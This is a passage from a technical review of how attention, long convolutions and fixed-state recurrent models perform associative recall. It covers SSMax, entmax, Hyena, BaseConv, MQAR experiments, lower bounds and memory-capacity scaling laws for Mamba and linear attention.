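Since the margin that a head needs grows with the logarithm of the length, an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by that logarithm. Zsámboki and colleagues trace the idea to work by Chiang and Cholak in 2022. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at it by experiment. In a language model of 162 million parameters, training could choose a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens. The multipliers it settled on closely followed a logarithmic curve. Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) builds this in by multiplying every score by $s\ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$:

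$$w_i = \frac{e^{(s \ln n)\, z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s \ln n)\, z_j}} = \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. As the sequence grows, the weight of the highest-scoring token approaches 1 if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than $1/s$. If all the scores are within $1/s$ of each other, the largest weight approaches zero, so a head can still spread its attention. With the same unscaled scores, a head that gives the answer a weight of 90 per cent among 64 tokens would give it 99.7 per cent among 65,536.

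Nakanishi then trained language models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and asked them to find a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The SSMax model was still reasonably accurate at about ten times the training length, while the ordinary softmax model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, even the best head of the softmax model gave the number almost no attention. But Nakanishi also changed the RoPE settings fiftyfold without retraining, and the softmax model performed poorly after that change even at lengths it had trained on, so some of its failure may come from the position encoding.

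Vasylenko and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because half the attention heads in every model used ALiBi and no model was changed after training. The language models had 420 million parameters and were trained on 2,048 tokens. In a simple needle-in-a-haystack test at 8,192 tokens, the softmax model found the needle 11.4 per cent of the time and the SSMax model 92.0 per cent. Both did poorly in a harder version at the same length, where the softmax model scored 0 per cent and the SSMax model 14.8 per cent.

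A model gains less if it switches to SSMax late. Nakanishi replaced softmax with SSMax in one model after pretraining and in another for the last eighth of pretraining. Both retrieved more than the softmax model but far less than the model that used SSMax from the start. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dilution for failures to retrieve documents from million-token contexts and also uses SSMax as one of its remedies.

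### Removing irrelevant tokens from the average

Softmax gives every token some weight, however low its score. Vasylenko and colleagues replace it with a function called α-entmax, which can give a weight of exactly zero. With their setting of α = 1.5, the weight of token $i$ is

$$w_i = \left[\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2} z_i - \tau\right)\right]^2,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to 1. If one token scores at least 2 points more than all the others, it gets the entire weight, whether there are 64 tokens or 65,536. With softmax, a margin of 13.3 secured only 90 per cent at the greater length. Even a margin of 1 keeps a weight of at least 25 per cent among any number of equal competitors.

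Plain α-entmax still did worse than softmax at 16,384 tokens in the recall test. A fixed degree of sparsity may be too strict for some heads and too loose for others, especially as the range of scores widens with length. Adaptive-Scalable Entmax (ASEntmax) therefore multiplies the scores by $\delta + \beta(\ln n)^{\gamma}$ before applying α-entmax. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the current token, and a negative $\gamma$ lets the head spread its attention more widely in longer sequences. The next table gives the recall results for models with ALiBi in half of their heads.

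| Attention | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.5% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| SSMax | 99.8% | 98.3% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| α-entmax | 99.2% | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| ASEntmax | 100% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

The result in the last row depends on both entmax and the position encoding. Softmax with the same adaptive scaling reached only 21.7 per cent at 65,536 tokens. Position encoding mattered just as much, since ASEntmax with RoPE fell to 66.9 per cent at only 128 tokens and 0.8 per cent at 256.

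The 95.3 per cent is impressive partly because the number of pairs grows with the gap. Pairs fill 80 per cent of each sequence and take up five tokens each, so a model trained on sequences of about ten pairs had to choose among about ten thousand. But the figure comes from the best run across three random seeds and several learning rates. For each run, Vasylenko and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best at eight times the training length, so they chose the model partly on its results at 512 tokens, though it had trained on no more than 64.

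A cruder way to get zeros is to keep only the $k$ highest scores and apply softmax to those. The sum then never has more than $k$ terms, and *DashAttention* (2026) proves that this prevents dilution. In the recall test of Vasylenko and colleagues, however, accuracy with $k$ = 32 fell from 99.9 per cent at 256 tokens to 6.2 per cent at 1,024. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that in Memory Mosaics, a related architecture without position encodings, entmax-type weights extrapolated well on this task but equal weights for the top $k$ tokens did not. Preventing dilution is evidently not enough for recall at longer lengths, and a fixed number of tokens seems to be a poor cut-off.

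Threshold relative attention, the mechanism that Opper and colleagues propose, deals with dilution and unseen distances together:

1. It discards every token whose score is zero or negative.
2. It counts distance only over the tokens that remain. If three are left, they are at distances 1, 2 and 3, even if thousands of discarded tokens lie between them.
3. It lowers the score of each remaining token according to that distance, at a rate that it computes from the current token.
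4. It applies softmax to the result.

The distances therefore stay small even in long sequences if few tokens pass the threshold. The mechanism also makes it easier to pick the most recent of several matches, which requires using both content and position. Under ordinary ALiBi, a strong preference for recent tokens would suppress attention to a distant match, while a weak preference might not separate two matches that are close to each other.

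Opper and colleagues trained small four-layer models on an induction task with inputs of up to 50 tokens, and averaged the results over four runs. Threshold relative attention scored 99.3 per cent on inputs of 200 to 300 tokens. The softmax baseline with RoPE scored 7.9 per cent on inputs of 50 to 100 tokens and zero on longer ones. The other seven baselines, including one without position encodings and one with a learned decay, also scored zero beyond 100 tokens.

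Dilution is a minor factor at these lengths, because going from 50 to 300 tokens raises the required margin by only 1.8. Opper and colleagues attribute the failure of the two most flexible baselines to the previous-token step, where they could not focus sharply enough on the neighbouring token. The study did not test a mixture of ALiBi heads and heads without positional encoding. In Vasylenko and colleagues' recall test, ordinary softmax with that mixture still scored 99.4 per cent at eight times the training length, so the new mechanism's advantage over a good softmax baseline is probably smaller than these figures imply.

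### Training at the tested length

All of these softmax models were perfect or nearly so at the lengths they had trained on, and lost accuracy only on longer sequences. Attention can stay accurate on longer sequences when researchers train a new model for each length. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that two-layer attention solved MQAR in every setting they tried, even at the smallest width and over a wide range of learning rates. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report 100 per cent accuracy for a transformer trained and tested on 137 tokens with 16 pairs, which it reached after 12 of 30 passes through the data.

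These sequences were short, but the dilution formula does not predict a sudden barrier at longer lengths. A margin of 13.3 is not extreme, and training on sequences of 65,536 tokens directly rewards reaching it, unlike training on sequences of 64. Training may still fail to find the circuit at that length, and in some experiments with very long training sequences, attention never learned the task.

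## How long convolutions recall, and why many queries defeat them

A long convolution applies the same filter whatever tokens the sequence contains, so H3 and Hyena need gates to distinguish one key from another. Both layers alternate between filtering the whole sequence and gating, which multiplies each position by numbers computed from the token there.

### One pair in an H3 layer

Like attention, H3 computes a $q$, a $k$ and a $v$ from each token. In the simplest case each of these is a single number, and the layer's output is

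$$y = q \odot \big(\psi * (v \odot (\varphi * k))\big),$$

where $*$ stands for convolution and $\odot$ for a gate. The filter $\varphi$ is short and delays its input by a step. The filter $\psi$ is as long as the sequence and holds on to whatever reaches it. Both come from small state space models.

Suppose that one channel (one entry of the layer's vectors) has learned to handle the key B. On the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 B, it works like this:

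```
token                    A  4  B  3  C  6  B
k: is this token B?      0  0  1  0  0  0  1
k delayed by one step    0  0  0  1  0  0  0
v: the digit, if any     0  4  0  3  0  6  0
delayed k times v        0  0  0  3  0  0  0
after the long filter    0  0  0  3  3  3  3
q: is this token B?      0  0  1  0  0  0  1
output                   0  0  0  0  0  0  3
```

The delayed $k$ is 1 only at the token after B, so the first gate lets the 3 through and blocks the 4 and the 6. The long filter in this example has a weight of 1 at every distance, so it keeps outputting the 3. The second gate lets the 3 through when B appears again. The delay does the same job as a previous-token head in a transformer. Fu and colleagues constructed weights by hand that let an H3 layer solve the task.

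With a flat filter, the gap makes no difference, but the filter also sums everything that passes the first gate. If the same channel also handled C, it would contain 3 + 6 by the time of the query and output 9. Each key therefore needs its own channel or a code spread over several channels. H3 can use such codes because it can take the outer product of whole vectors and filter every entry of the resulting table. Its memory is then much like Kohonen's matrix and has the same crosstalk.

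### Hyena and its generated filters

*Hyena Hierarchy* turned the pattern into a recurrence with any number of rounds, $M$. From the input it computes $v$ and a set of gates $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(M)}$, each of which first goes through a short convolution. Then

$$z^{(1)} = v, \qquad z^{(n+1)}_t = x^{(n)}_t \cdot \big(h^{(n)} * z^{(n)}\big)_t, \qquad y = z^{(M+1)}.$$

Each round filters the previous result with $h^{(n)}$ and multiplies it by a gate. Two rounds with state-space filters give H3, and one round gives Gated State Spaces.

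Each round takes about $N \log_2 N$ steps per channel, or about a million at 65,536 tokens, compared with 2.1 billion comparisons for an attention head. The measured advantage was smaller, with Hyena running about twice as fast as an optimised version of attention at 8,000 tokens and about 100 times as fast at 64,000.

Storing a single long filter directly would take 33.6 million parameters with 512 channels and 65,536 positions, and doubling the length would double that number. Hyena instead generates the filter with a small neural network, which takes a position $t$ (encoded as sines and cosines) and returns the weight at that distance for every channel. The number of parameters therefore does not depend on the sequence length.

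Small networks tend to produce smooth curves, but a filter that fetches a token from exactly 40 places back needs a sharp spike. The network therefore uses sine functions internally, which make rapid changes easier to learn. Hyena also multiplies the filter by an exponentially decaying window whose rate varies by channel, so that some channels cover short distances and others long ones. A constant added to the window keeps it from forcing distant weights to zero.

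*Hyena Hierarchy* compared six ways of building the filters inside a two-round layer. The generated filters did best at recall, and their lead grew with sequence length and vocabulary size. Hyena still scored 97.2 per cent at 131,000 tokens.

### Why the early tests were easy

Fu and colleagues had tested H3 on the induction-head task, which has a load of one, as well as on associative recall.

| Accuracy of two-layer models | Attention | H3 | S4D | Gated State Spaces | Chance |
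|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall, 20 tokens | 100% | 99.8% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 25% |
| Induction head, 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 5% |

S4D and Gated State Spaces did far better at recalling one of several pairs than at remembering a single token, even allowing for the different chance levels. The recall test must have been easy, because its vocabulary had only ten symbols. A chance level of 25 per cent suggests four possible values, which leaves at most six keys. Twenty tokens have room for about nine pairs, so some pairs had to occur more than once. With so few keys, even a narrow layer can use a separate channel for each one.

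Making such a test longer does not necessarily make it harder. *Orchid* (Karami and Ghodsi, 2024) reports that Hyena's accuracy with a vocabulary of 20 rose from 93 per cent at 128 tokens to 99 per cent at 512, 99.6 per cent at 2,000 and 100 per cent at 8,000 and 32,000. Repeated pairs probably explain much of this. If ten of the symbols are keys and each pair's key is drawn uniformly at random, the chance that a given key is absent from the last 44 pairs is $0.9^{44}$, or about 1 per cent. A filter that reached back only 88 tokens would therefore find a copy of the right pair about 99 per cent of the time, even in a sequence of 32,000 tokens.

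### One filter for every gap

Without repetition and with thousands of keys, a convolution has a harder problem. This is the multi-query sequence from the description of the test:

```
D 7 A 2 F 9 C 4 A 5 C 0 3 8 F 1 6 2 D 8
```

When A appears again, its value is 5 places back. The value is 3 places back for C, 9 for F and 17 for D. A filter with a spike at distance 5 fetches the correct 2 for A. But it reaches back 5 places at every position, so for C it fetches 9, which is F's value, and for F and D it fetches padding. Gates can suppress the wrong results but cannot make the filter reach a different distance. Adding spikes at 3, 9 and 17 would mix several tokens into each answer. The distances will also be different in the next sequence, but the filter will stay the same because it is part of the model's weights.

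Attention avoids the problem because it compares tokens first and then moves the value from wherever the match was. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, describe a two-layer convolutional solution that has to work in the opposite order:

1. The first layer uses a separate filter for every possible distance, each in its own channels, so every position receives a copy of every earlier token.
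2. A gate and a feed-forward network compare the current token with all these copies and mark the distance at which it matches.
3. The second layer shifts the sequence by every distance again, one place less each time, because the value comes one place after the key.
4. A gate uses the mark from the first layer to remove everything except the value.

The vectors must be wide enough to hold a copy of the whole sequence, so their width must grow in proportion to its length. Eyuboglu and colleagues add that every solution they knew of with a fixed number of layers had this property.

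One query per sequence is enough to cause the difficulty, because the gap between the query and the matching key varies from one sequence to the next and the same filters have to handle every gap. The older tests were easier mainly because they had few keys and repeated the pairs. MQAR increased both the vocabulary and the number of queries, so convolutions' failure on it does not show how much of the extra difficulty comes from the number of queries.

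### The multi-query experiment

Arora and colleagues measured how wide a model has to be to solve MQAR. They compared attention with H3, Hyena, RWKV (a recurrent language model whose 2023 version can be rewritten as a gated convolution) and BaseConv, a minimal gated convolution of their own. The set-up was as follows:

- The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, and the sequences had 64, 128, 256 or 512.
- The models had two layers, each with one attention or convolution part and one feed-forward network, and widths of 64, 128, 256 or 512.
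- The attention models had a single head and learned position encodings, while the pure convolution models had no position encodings.
- Training consisted of 64 passes through 100,000 sequences, and the test set had 3,000.
- The four learning rates for each architecture ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01.

Attention with a width of 64 solved the task perfectly at every length. The gated convolutions passed 90 per cent accuracy only when their width at least matched the sequence length, so 512 tokens required at least 512 channels. Arora and colleagues concluded that the required width grows at least linearly with length.

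The result closely matches the two-layer solution above, but the measurement is coarse. The tested widths double at each step, so a model that fails at 256 and succeeds at 512 might have needed any width between the two. If the convolutions did succeed once width equalled length, the required width grew by a factor between 2 and 8 as the length grew from 128 to 512. That range is consistent with linear growth, but also with noticeably slower or faster growth, so extrapolating to tens of thousands of tokens would be a guess.

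According to the paper, the number of pairs in the experiment stayed constant as the sequences grew. A model that used a flat filter and sorted its memory by key, as in the H3 example, should need about the same width at every length. The width needed did depend on length, which suggests that the trained models were sorting by distance instead. Arora and colleagues also believe that trained convolutions learn approximate solutions that cover only some of the gaps.

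If the width has to match the sequence length $N$, long convolutions are no longer efficient. The convolutions in one layer take about $N^2 \log N$ steps, and an ordinary projection from $N$ channels to $N$ channels at every position takes another $N^3$. Attention with a fixed width takes about $N^2$. At 65,536 tokens, a single projection matrix would have 4.3 billion parameters. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore argue for comparing architectures by the computation they need to solve a task rather than by the computation in one layer.

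### What the theory of BaseConv proves

A BaseConv layer multiplies a projection of its input by a convolution of the same input:

$$y = (uW + b_1) \odot (h * u + b_2).$$

BaseConv uses only addition and multiplication, so a stack of BaseConv layers computes a polynomial in the input. Arora and colleagues proved that BaseConv can simulate any computation built from these two operations, with only logarithmic factors of overhead in parameters and layers. BaseConv and Hyena can simulate each other with a constant factor of overhead, so results about one also apply to the other.

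The next table lists the solutions to MQAR that Arora and colleagues constructed. $N$ is the sequence length, $c$ is the vocabulary size and $t$ is the number of distinct gaps. A one-hot code gives each token in the vocabulary its own entry.

| Model | Layers | Parameters, up to constant and logarithmic factors | Token codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Constant | $c^2$ | One-hot |
| BaseConv, fixed filters | Power of $\log N$ | $N \log c$ | About $\log c$ bits |
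| BaseConv, filters computed from the input | Constant | $t \cdot N c$ | One-hot |

The fixed-filter construction searches nested intervals of the sequence in parallel, so it needs more layers as the sequence grows. It proves that a solution of this size exists but doesn't rule out a smaller one, although Arora and colleagues cite it in their introduction as showing that the width of a gated convolution must grow with the sequence length. Part of the growth in its parameter count comes from storing each filter directly, with an entry for every position. The evidence that width must grow with length therefore comes from the experiment with two-layer models.

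A deep, narrow convolution could in principle avoid the need for width, but training may not reach that solution. Okpekpe and Orvieto report that using more than two layers did not further improve results on MQAR.

Proofs of what convolutions cannot do came later. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, derived a minimum depth from the degree of the polynomial:

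1. A BaseConv layer multiplies two quantities that are both linear in its input, so each layer can at most double the degree. After $L$ layers the degree is at most $2^L$.
2. Suppose that every token has the shortest possible code, a string of $d = \log_2 c$ bits. Checking that two tokens agree in every bit takes a polynomial of degree $2d$.
3. Multiplying the result by a bit of the value raises the degree to $2d + 1$, and on inputs of zeros and ones no polynomial of lower degree gives the same answers.
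4. An exact solution therefore requires $2^L \ge 2d + 1$.

For a vocabulary of 8,192, $d$ is 13 and the degree is 27, so BaseConv needs at least five layers. Attention needs only a constant number. The two-layer models in the experiment could do better than this bound suggests because their codes were learned and much wider, and because they had feed-forward networks between the convolutions. The bound also depends on the vocabulary, not the sequence length, so it can't explain why longer sequences required wider models.

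Another theorem in the same paper does involve length, and it applies even to a single query. It uses the game described earlier, in which Alice holds a list of bits and Bob wants one of them. Alice inserts all the pairs into the model's polynomial, which leaves only the $d$ entries of the query unknown, and sends Bob the coefficients. There are at most about $d^{2^L}$ of them, and together they must convey about $N$ bits. It follows that the number of layers has to grow at least as fast as

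$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} \log\log N \quad \text{for widths up to } 2^{(\log N)^{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

Therefore, no fixed depth is enough for all lengths at such widths. But the bound is very weak at practical sizes. For 65,536 tokens and a width of 256, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and the formula gives a minimum of half a layer. The theorem does not cover widths that grow in proportion to the length, or even to a small power of it. *Just read twice* (2024) extends the argument to prompts given to a model twice in a row, so repeating the whole input does not remove the lower bound on depth.

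The 2024 paper also shows that BaseConv can simulate linear attention, but the number of layers it needs grows as a power of a logarithm. Convolutions can therefore reproduce the key-sorted memory of a fixed-state model, though they appear to do so inefficiently.

### Filters computed from the input

A filter can handle different gaps more efficiently if the model computes it from the sequence. One way is to slide the sequence over itself and count the matches at each distance, an operation called autocorrelation. In the 20-token example, the repeated keys produce matches at distances of 4, 6, 10 and 18, and a repeated padding token adds one at 14. A filter with spikes one place short of the four key distances would retrieve the four values.

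A single filter with all four spikes would still mix up the answers. At the second A, it would return both the correct 2, from five places back, and the 9 from three places back. The construction in the table therefore uses a separate filter for each gap and uses the gates to select between them. It needs few filters if a sequence contains only a few distinct gaps, but with 64 queries at random positions, it could need nearly 64.

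Arora and colleagues tested two versions of BaseConv with such filters. When a hand-written program compared the tokens and built the filters, the required width stayed nearly constant as sequences grew. When the model computed the filters by autocorrelation, it needed less width than with fixed filters but did not do as well as the hand-written version. This gap suggests that part of the difficulty is learning to detect matching tokens.

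The 2024 paper considers compact codes, which represent each of $c$ tokens with $p$ ones in a vector of $p \cdot c^{1/p}$ entries. It proves that BaseConv needs at least about $\log_2(2p)$ layers to solve MQAR with these codes, even if its filters depend on the input. With 8,192 tokens and two ones per code, the vector has about 181 entries and BaseConv needs at least two layers.

A more serious obstacle is that a language model must predict each token from earlier ones only, while a filter computed from the whole sequence contains information about later tokens. In the example, the match at distance 18 exists only because D appears again near the end, so the model could not use that filter at the second A, ten tokens earlier. Computing a new filter at every position would avoid this but would lose the speed of a single long convolution. Arora and colleagues judged that adding a small amount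 of attention would be simpler and perhaps more efficient.

Karami and Ghodsi built a model, Orchid, around an input-dependent filter. One version of the filter applies a short convolution to the input, takes the Fourier transform and keeps only the magnitudes, an operation closely related to autocorrelation. Shifting the whole sequence does not change the magnitudes, so the filter depends on the distances between tokens, not their absolute positions. Orchid scored 100 per cent on single-query recall at every length from 128 to 128,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 20. The transformer also scored 100 per cent up to 8,000 tokens, but beyond that it ran out of memory or did not finish within a week.

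With one query at the end, each sequence requires only one shift, which is the easiest case for an input-dependent filter. Orchid's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle sequences with many different gaps. Karami and Ghodsi also state that the current design is not suited to models that generate text from left to right. Their language experiments used models like BERT, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

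### Better tuning and shorter filters

Some of the failure in the original experiment came from training. Hyena learns MQAR only within a narrow range of learning rates, which a search over four values can miss. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched more finely and got better results for all the recurrent and convolutional models they tested. Mamba improved enough to solve the task on sequences much longer than its width. Hyena also improved, so convolutions need less width than the original experiment suggested, but at small widths Hyena still did much worse than attention.

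Experiments by Arora and colleagues in 2024 support the same conclusion. Models trained on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs had to recall up to 256 pairs from sequences of 1,024 tokens. With the same amount of memory during generation, H3 and Hyena recalled much less than Mamba. H3 and Hyena used fixed filters, whereas Mamba's update depends on the token it is reading.

Recent designs often use only a short convolution to bind each key to its value, and rely on another mechanism to carry information across the long gap. In 2026, Boesch and Wee switched this convolution on and off in several fixed-state models while keeping the size of the recurrent memory the same. Turning it on raised recall accuracy by about 45 percentage points, a larger effect than that of any other component they varied.

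The benefit of the short convolution depended on the model and its tuning. Without it, Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, scored at most 17.2 per cent at any setting tested, and the convolution still added 42 points after tuning. For models that erase a key's old value before writing a new one, tuning reduced the benefit to about 13 points. Okpekpe and Orvieto, by contrast, found that the original Mamba could still recall without its short convolution. The two studies used different models and settings, so the convolution may matter most when the rest of the layer cannot combine neighbouring tokens well.

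*Parallel Causal Associative Fields* (2026) uses convolutions only to model local context, and they span five tokens. For recall, the model stores a record of each earlier position, with an address computed from the last few tokens, a key vector and the token that came next. It looks up likely matches by address, key vector similarity or both. The lookup can reach any earlier record directly, so the model does not need a filter for each distance.

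## How many pairs a fixed-size memory holds

A convolution looks up past tokens by distance, whereas a fixed-state model looks them up by key. Without decay, a fixed-state model can therefore find a pair 500 tokens back as easily as one 5 tokens back. Its capacity is limited because it stores every pair in the same set of numbers, where the pairs interfere with one another. The number of pairs it can hold depends mostly on the size of that set, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate.

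### Interference between keys

Take a linear attention layer without decay, in which a short convolution has already attached each key to its value. After $K$ pairs, its memory is the sum of $K$ outer products. (The matrix is called $M$ here, because $S$ will stand for the state size.)

$$M = \sum_{j=1}^{K} k_j v_j^{\top}$$

If every key vector has length 1, reading the memory with the key of pair $m$ gives

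$$M^{\top} k_m = v_m + \sum_{j \ne m} (k_j \cdot k_m)\, v_j .$$

The sum on the right is Kohonen's crosstalk. It vanishes if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space of 16 dimensions has room for only 16 such keys. Far more keys fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles, so a model can store more pairs if it tolerates some noise.

To estimate the noise, suppose each key has $N$ entries, each value has $D$ entries, and all of these vectors point in random directions. The state size is then $S = ND$.

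1. The model scores each candidate value by its dot product with the readout. The right value scores 1, plus noise.
2. Each of the other stored pairs adds the product of two random overlaps, one between keys and one between values. These have variances of $1/N$ and $1/D$, so their product has a variance of $1/S$.
3. With $K$ pairs in the memory, the noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{K/S}$.
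4. Wrong candidates score zero plus noise of the same size. The best of $V$ candidates therefore scores about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ standard deviations above zero.
5. The right value wins about half the time when these two scores are equal, which happens at

$$K \approx \frac{S}{2 \ln V}.$$

For a state with 1,024 entries and 4,096 candidate values, the estimate is about 60 pairs. Quadrupling the number of candidates to 16,384 only lowers the estimate to about 53, while doubling the size of the state doubles the number of pairs.

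Koren and colleagues extend this argument to other loads. They estimate the probability of a correct answer as

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{S/K} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The table applies their formula to the same example.

| Pairs stored | Estimated accuracy | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Almost 100% | 16 |
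| 32 | 94% | 30 |
| 48 | 71% | 34 |
| 64 | 47% | 30 |
| 96 | 21% | 20 |

Accuracy declines gradually as the load grows, so the memory has no sharp limit. "Capacity" can mean either the load at which half the answers are right (about 60 in this example) or the largest number of right answers at any load (about 34).

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* measured the second quantity in small models trained on MQAR for 128 passes through 100,000 sequences, with a vocabulary of 8,192, half of it values. With four heads of 16 by 16 entries, or 1,024 in all, the number of correctly retrieved pairs approached 32. Models with 256 and 4,096 entries had the same ratio, about one correct answer per 32 entries. With a vocabulary of 32,768, the ratio was one per 36. Only half the answers are right at that load, so the estimate of $S/(2 \ln V)$ has to be halved, which gives one per 33 for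 the smaller vocabulary and one per 39 for the larger.

The agreement is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The highest of 4,096 random scores is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, while $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ gives 4.1. Using the lower figure would raise the estimate from about 60 pairs to 79. But the simple calculation also ignores the overlap between wrong candidates and the right value. In a state with four 16-by-16 heads, this overlap adds as much noise as 16 extra pairs and brings the estimate back down to 63. Trained models also don't have to use random vectors. The derivation is best taken as an estimate of capacity's order of magnitude and how it grows.

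The prediction that only the total number of entries matters was largely correct. The study varied the model's width from 32 to 512, its parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million and its number of heads from 1 to 16, adjusting the other dimensions to keep the state size fixed. Most of these models stayed close to the same ratio. The largest exceptions were narrow models with the largest state, and some layouts with few heads and very unequal key and value dimensions. Adding parameters without increasing the state size improved recall only slightly.

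### The scaling law in Mamba

The calculation leaves out Mamba's gates, nonlinear functions and decay, so Mamba's capacity might have followed a different rule. Koren and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from a single-layer model trained on 16 pairs in 64 tokens. Accuracy was still 100 per cent when only linear attention with a two-token convolution in front remained. When they removed the convolution too, accuracy fell to 6 per cent, the rate for guessing among 16 values.

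Koren and colleagues also looked for the pairs inside trained models. The state of a trained layer looks like random numbers, but multiplying it by the model's input and output projections recovers an approximate table of keys against values, with large entries where the sequence had pairs. They compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that assigns each key a computed address, but the comparison is loose because Mamba spreads each pair over the whole state.

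A full table with a row and a column for every token would need about a million entries for a vocabulary of 1,024. Koren and colleagues report that a Mamba layer with $N = 32$ and $D = 64$ solved an MQAR task with that vocabulary perfectly. In general, they derive that reliable recall requires

$$ND \propto K \log V,$$

so the state has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. A guarantee of perfect recall on every possible sequence would need much more, with $ND$ growing as the square of $K \log V$, because in the worst case all the crosstalk has the same sign. In a typical sequence most of it cancels out.

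To test the law, Koren and colleagues trained hundreds of combinations of $N$ and $D$ with three to five random seeds each, and kept the best seed. The accuracies fell close to the predicted curve when plotted against a single quantity that combines $N$, $D$ and $K$. Adding layers had a similar effect to adding state. One layer with $N = 12$, two with 6, three with 4 and four with 3 all scored about 38 per cent. The complete Mamba followed a curve of the same form, but each stored pair counted about half as much. They fitted that factor to the data and do not explain it. One possible reason is that Mamba's state has $2ND$ entries, and the simplified circuit uses only the half that holds values. The full model may also use the other half.

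The law was less exact at larger sizes. With $N = 75$, $D = 150$, vocabularies of up to 50,000 and sequences of up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy still fell as the vocabulary grew, but on the theory's scale it fell 1.2 to 1.6 times as steeply as predicted. A designer who relied on the law for a large vocabulary would probably choose too small a state.

The same analysis shows how padding can use up memory even when the load is constant. If the program pads with random tokens, about a quarter of neighbouring tokens in the padding happen to be a key followed by a value. A simple additive memory cannot tell them from real pairs, so it stores them too. By position $t$ it has stored about

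$$K + \frac{t - 2K}{4}$$

pairs, real and accidental. With 64 real pairs and 4,096 tokens, that comes to 1,056. A model tested this way could fail on long sequences because its memory has filled up with accidental pairs, whether or not it loses content over long gaps. Padding with a single special token avoids the problem.

### Limits that apply to any update rule

A better rule for writing and reading might fit more pairs into the same state, but there is a limit. In the game with Alice and Bob, Alice could run a fixed-state model over her pairs and send Bob the resulting state. Bob would then feed in his key and read off the value. Because Bob can recover any of the values from the state, it must contain about as much information as all of them together. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues used this argument in their 2024 paper on linear attention to prove that the state of any recurrent model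 must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence it has to recall.

Koren and colleagues prove a version that includes the vocabulary:

1. $K$ values drawn at random from $V$ possibilities contain $K \log_2 V$ bits.
2. A state with $S$ entries of $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bS}$ different forms, so it can hold at most $bS$ bits about the values.
3. Starting from the same state, one can run the model once with each key and collect all $K$ answers.
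4. If the model is nearly always right, those answers reveal nearly all the values. Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a guess to the information behind it, then gives a bound of roughly

$$bS \ge (1 - \delta)\, K \log_2 V$$

for a small error rate $\delta$.

The proof holds however the model updates its state, whether by decay, the delta rule or any nonlinear recurrence. At a fixed precision, no update rule can make the required state size grow more slowly than $K \log V$, so the scaling law for Mamba is the best possible in form.

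However, the trained models retrieved far fewer pairs than the bound allows. With 1,024 entries of 16 bits and 4,096 possible values, the bound is about 1,365 pairs, and the models retrieved 32. Each correct answer carries 12 bits, so this is about 0.38 bits per entry. That is less than the 0.69 bits that Willshaw calculated for a single on-off switch, because crosstalk obscures the finer digits of each entry. Much denser storage is possible in principle, but a layer would need a different way of writing and reading, which it would have to learn in training.

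In practice, designers have mostly improved recall by enlarging the state. In 2024, Arora and colleagues described a trade-off between recall and throughput. When they varied how much memory each architecture used during generation, recall within an architecture generally improved with more memory. But the model has to read and update that memory for every token, so a larger state also slows generation.

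Copying a random string has a similar bound. To copy the string correctly at least half the time, a state space model needs memory proportional to the string's length times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Jelassi and colleagues proved this in 2024, and *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024) restates it. Once the model has read the string, its state determines everything it will write, so a memory of $B$ bits can produce at most $2^B$ different copies. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ equally likely strings of length $L$, so to get half of them right, $B$ must be at least $L \log_2 V - 1$.

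Nishikawa and Suzuki also prove that two convolution layers with feed-forward networks around them can copy strings and solve associative recall, and that the number of parameters only has to grow as a power of a logarithm. This is compatible with the bound, which concerns what a model stores while generating text. Their convolutions span the entire input, so the model would have to store all of it. The theorem shows that convolutions need not become wider in proportion to the sequence if the networks between them are deep enough. But it is of little practical use, because the size limit for recall grows as the thirteenth power of the logarithm of the vocabulary, which for 8,192 tokens is more than two trillion.

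### Writing a new value under an old key

So far each key has had only one value. If a key comes back with a different value, an additive memory adds the new value to the old one and returns a mixture of both. The delta rule avoids this by reading what the memory currently returns for the key and writing only the difference:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - M_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}$$

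The write strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Straight after an update, the memory returns exactly the new value if $\beta_t = 1$, and the average of the old readout and the new value if $\beta_t = 0.5$.

A small example shows what the rule does and does not fix. Let the values be single numbers and the two keys be $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, which overlap by 0.6. The table shows what each memory returns after each write when $\beta = 1$.

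| After writing | Correct for $a$, $b$ | Additive memory | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 under $a$ | 2, none | 2, 1.2 | 2, 1.2 |
| 5 under $b$ | 2, 5 | 5, 6.2 | 4.3, 5 |
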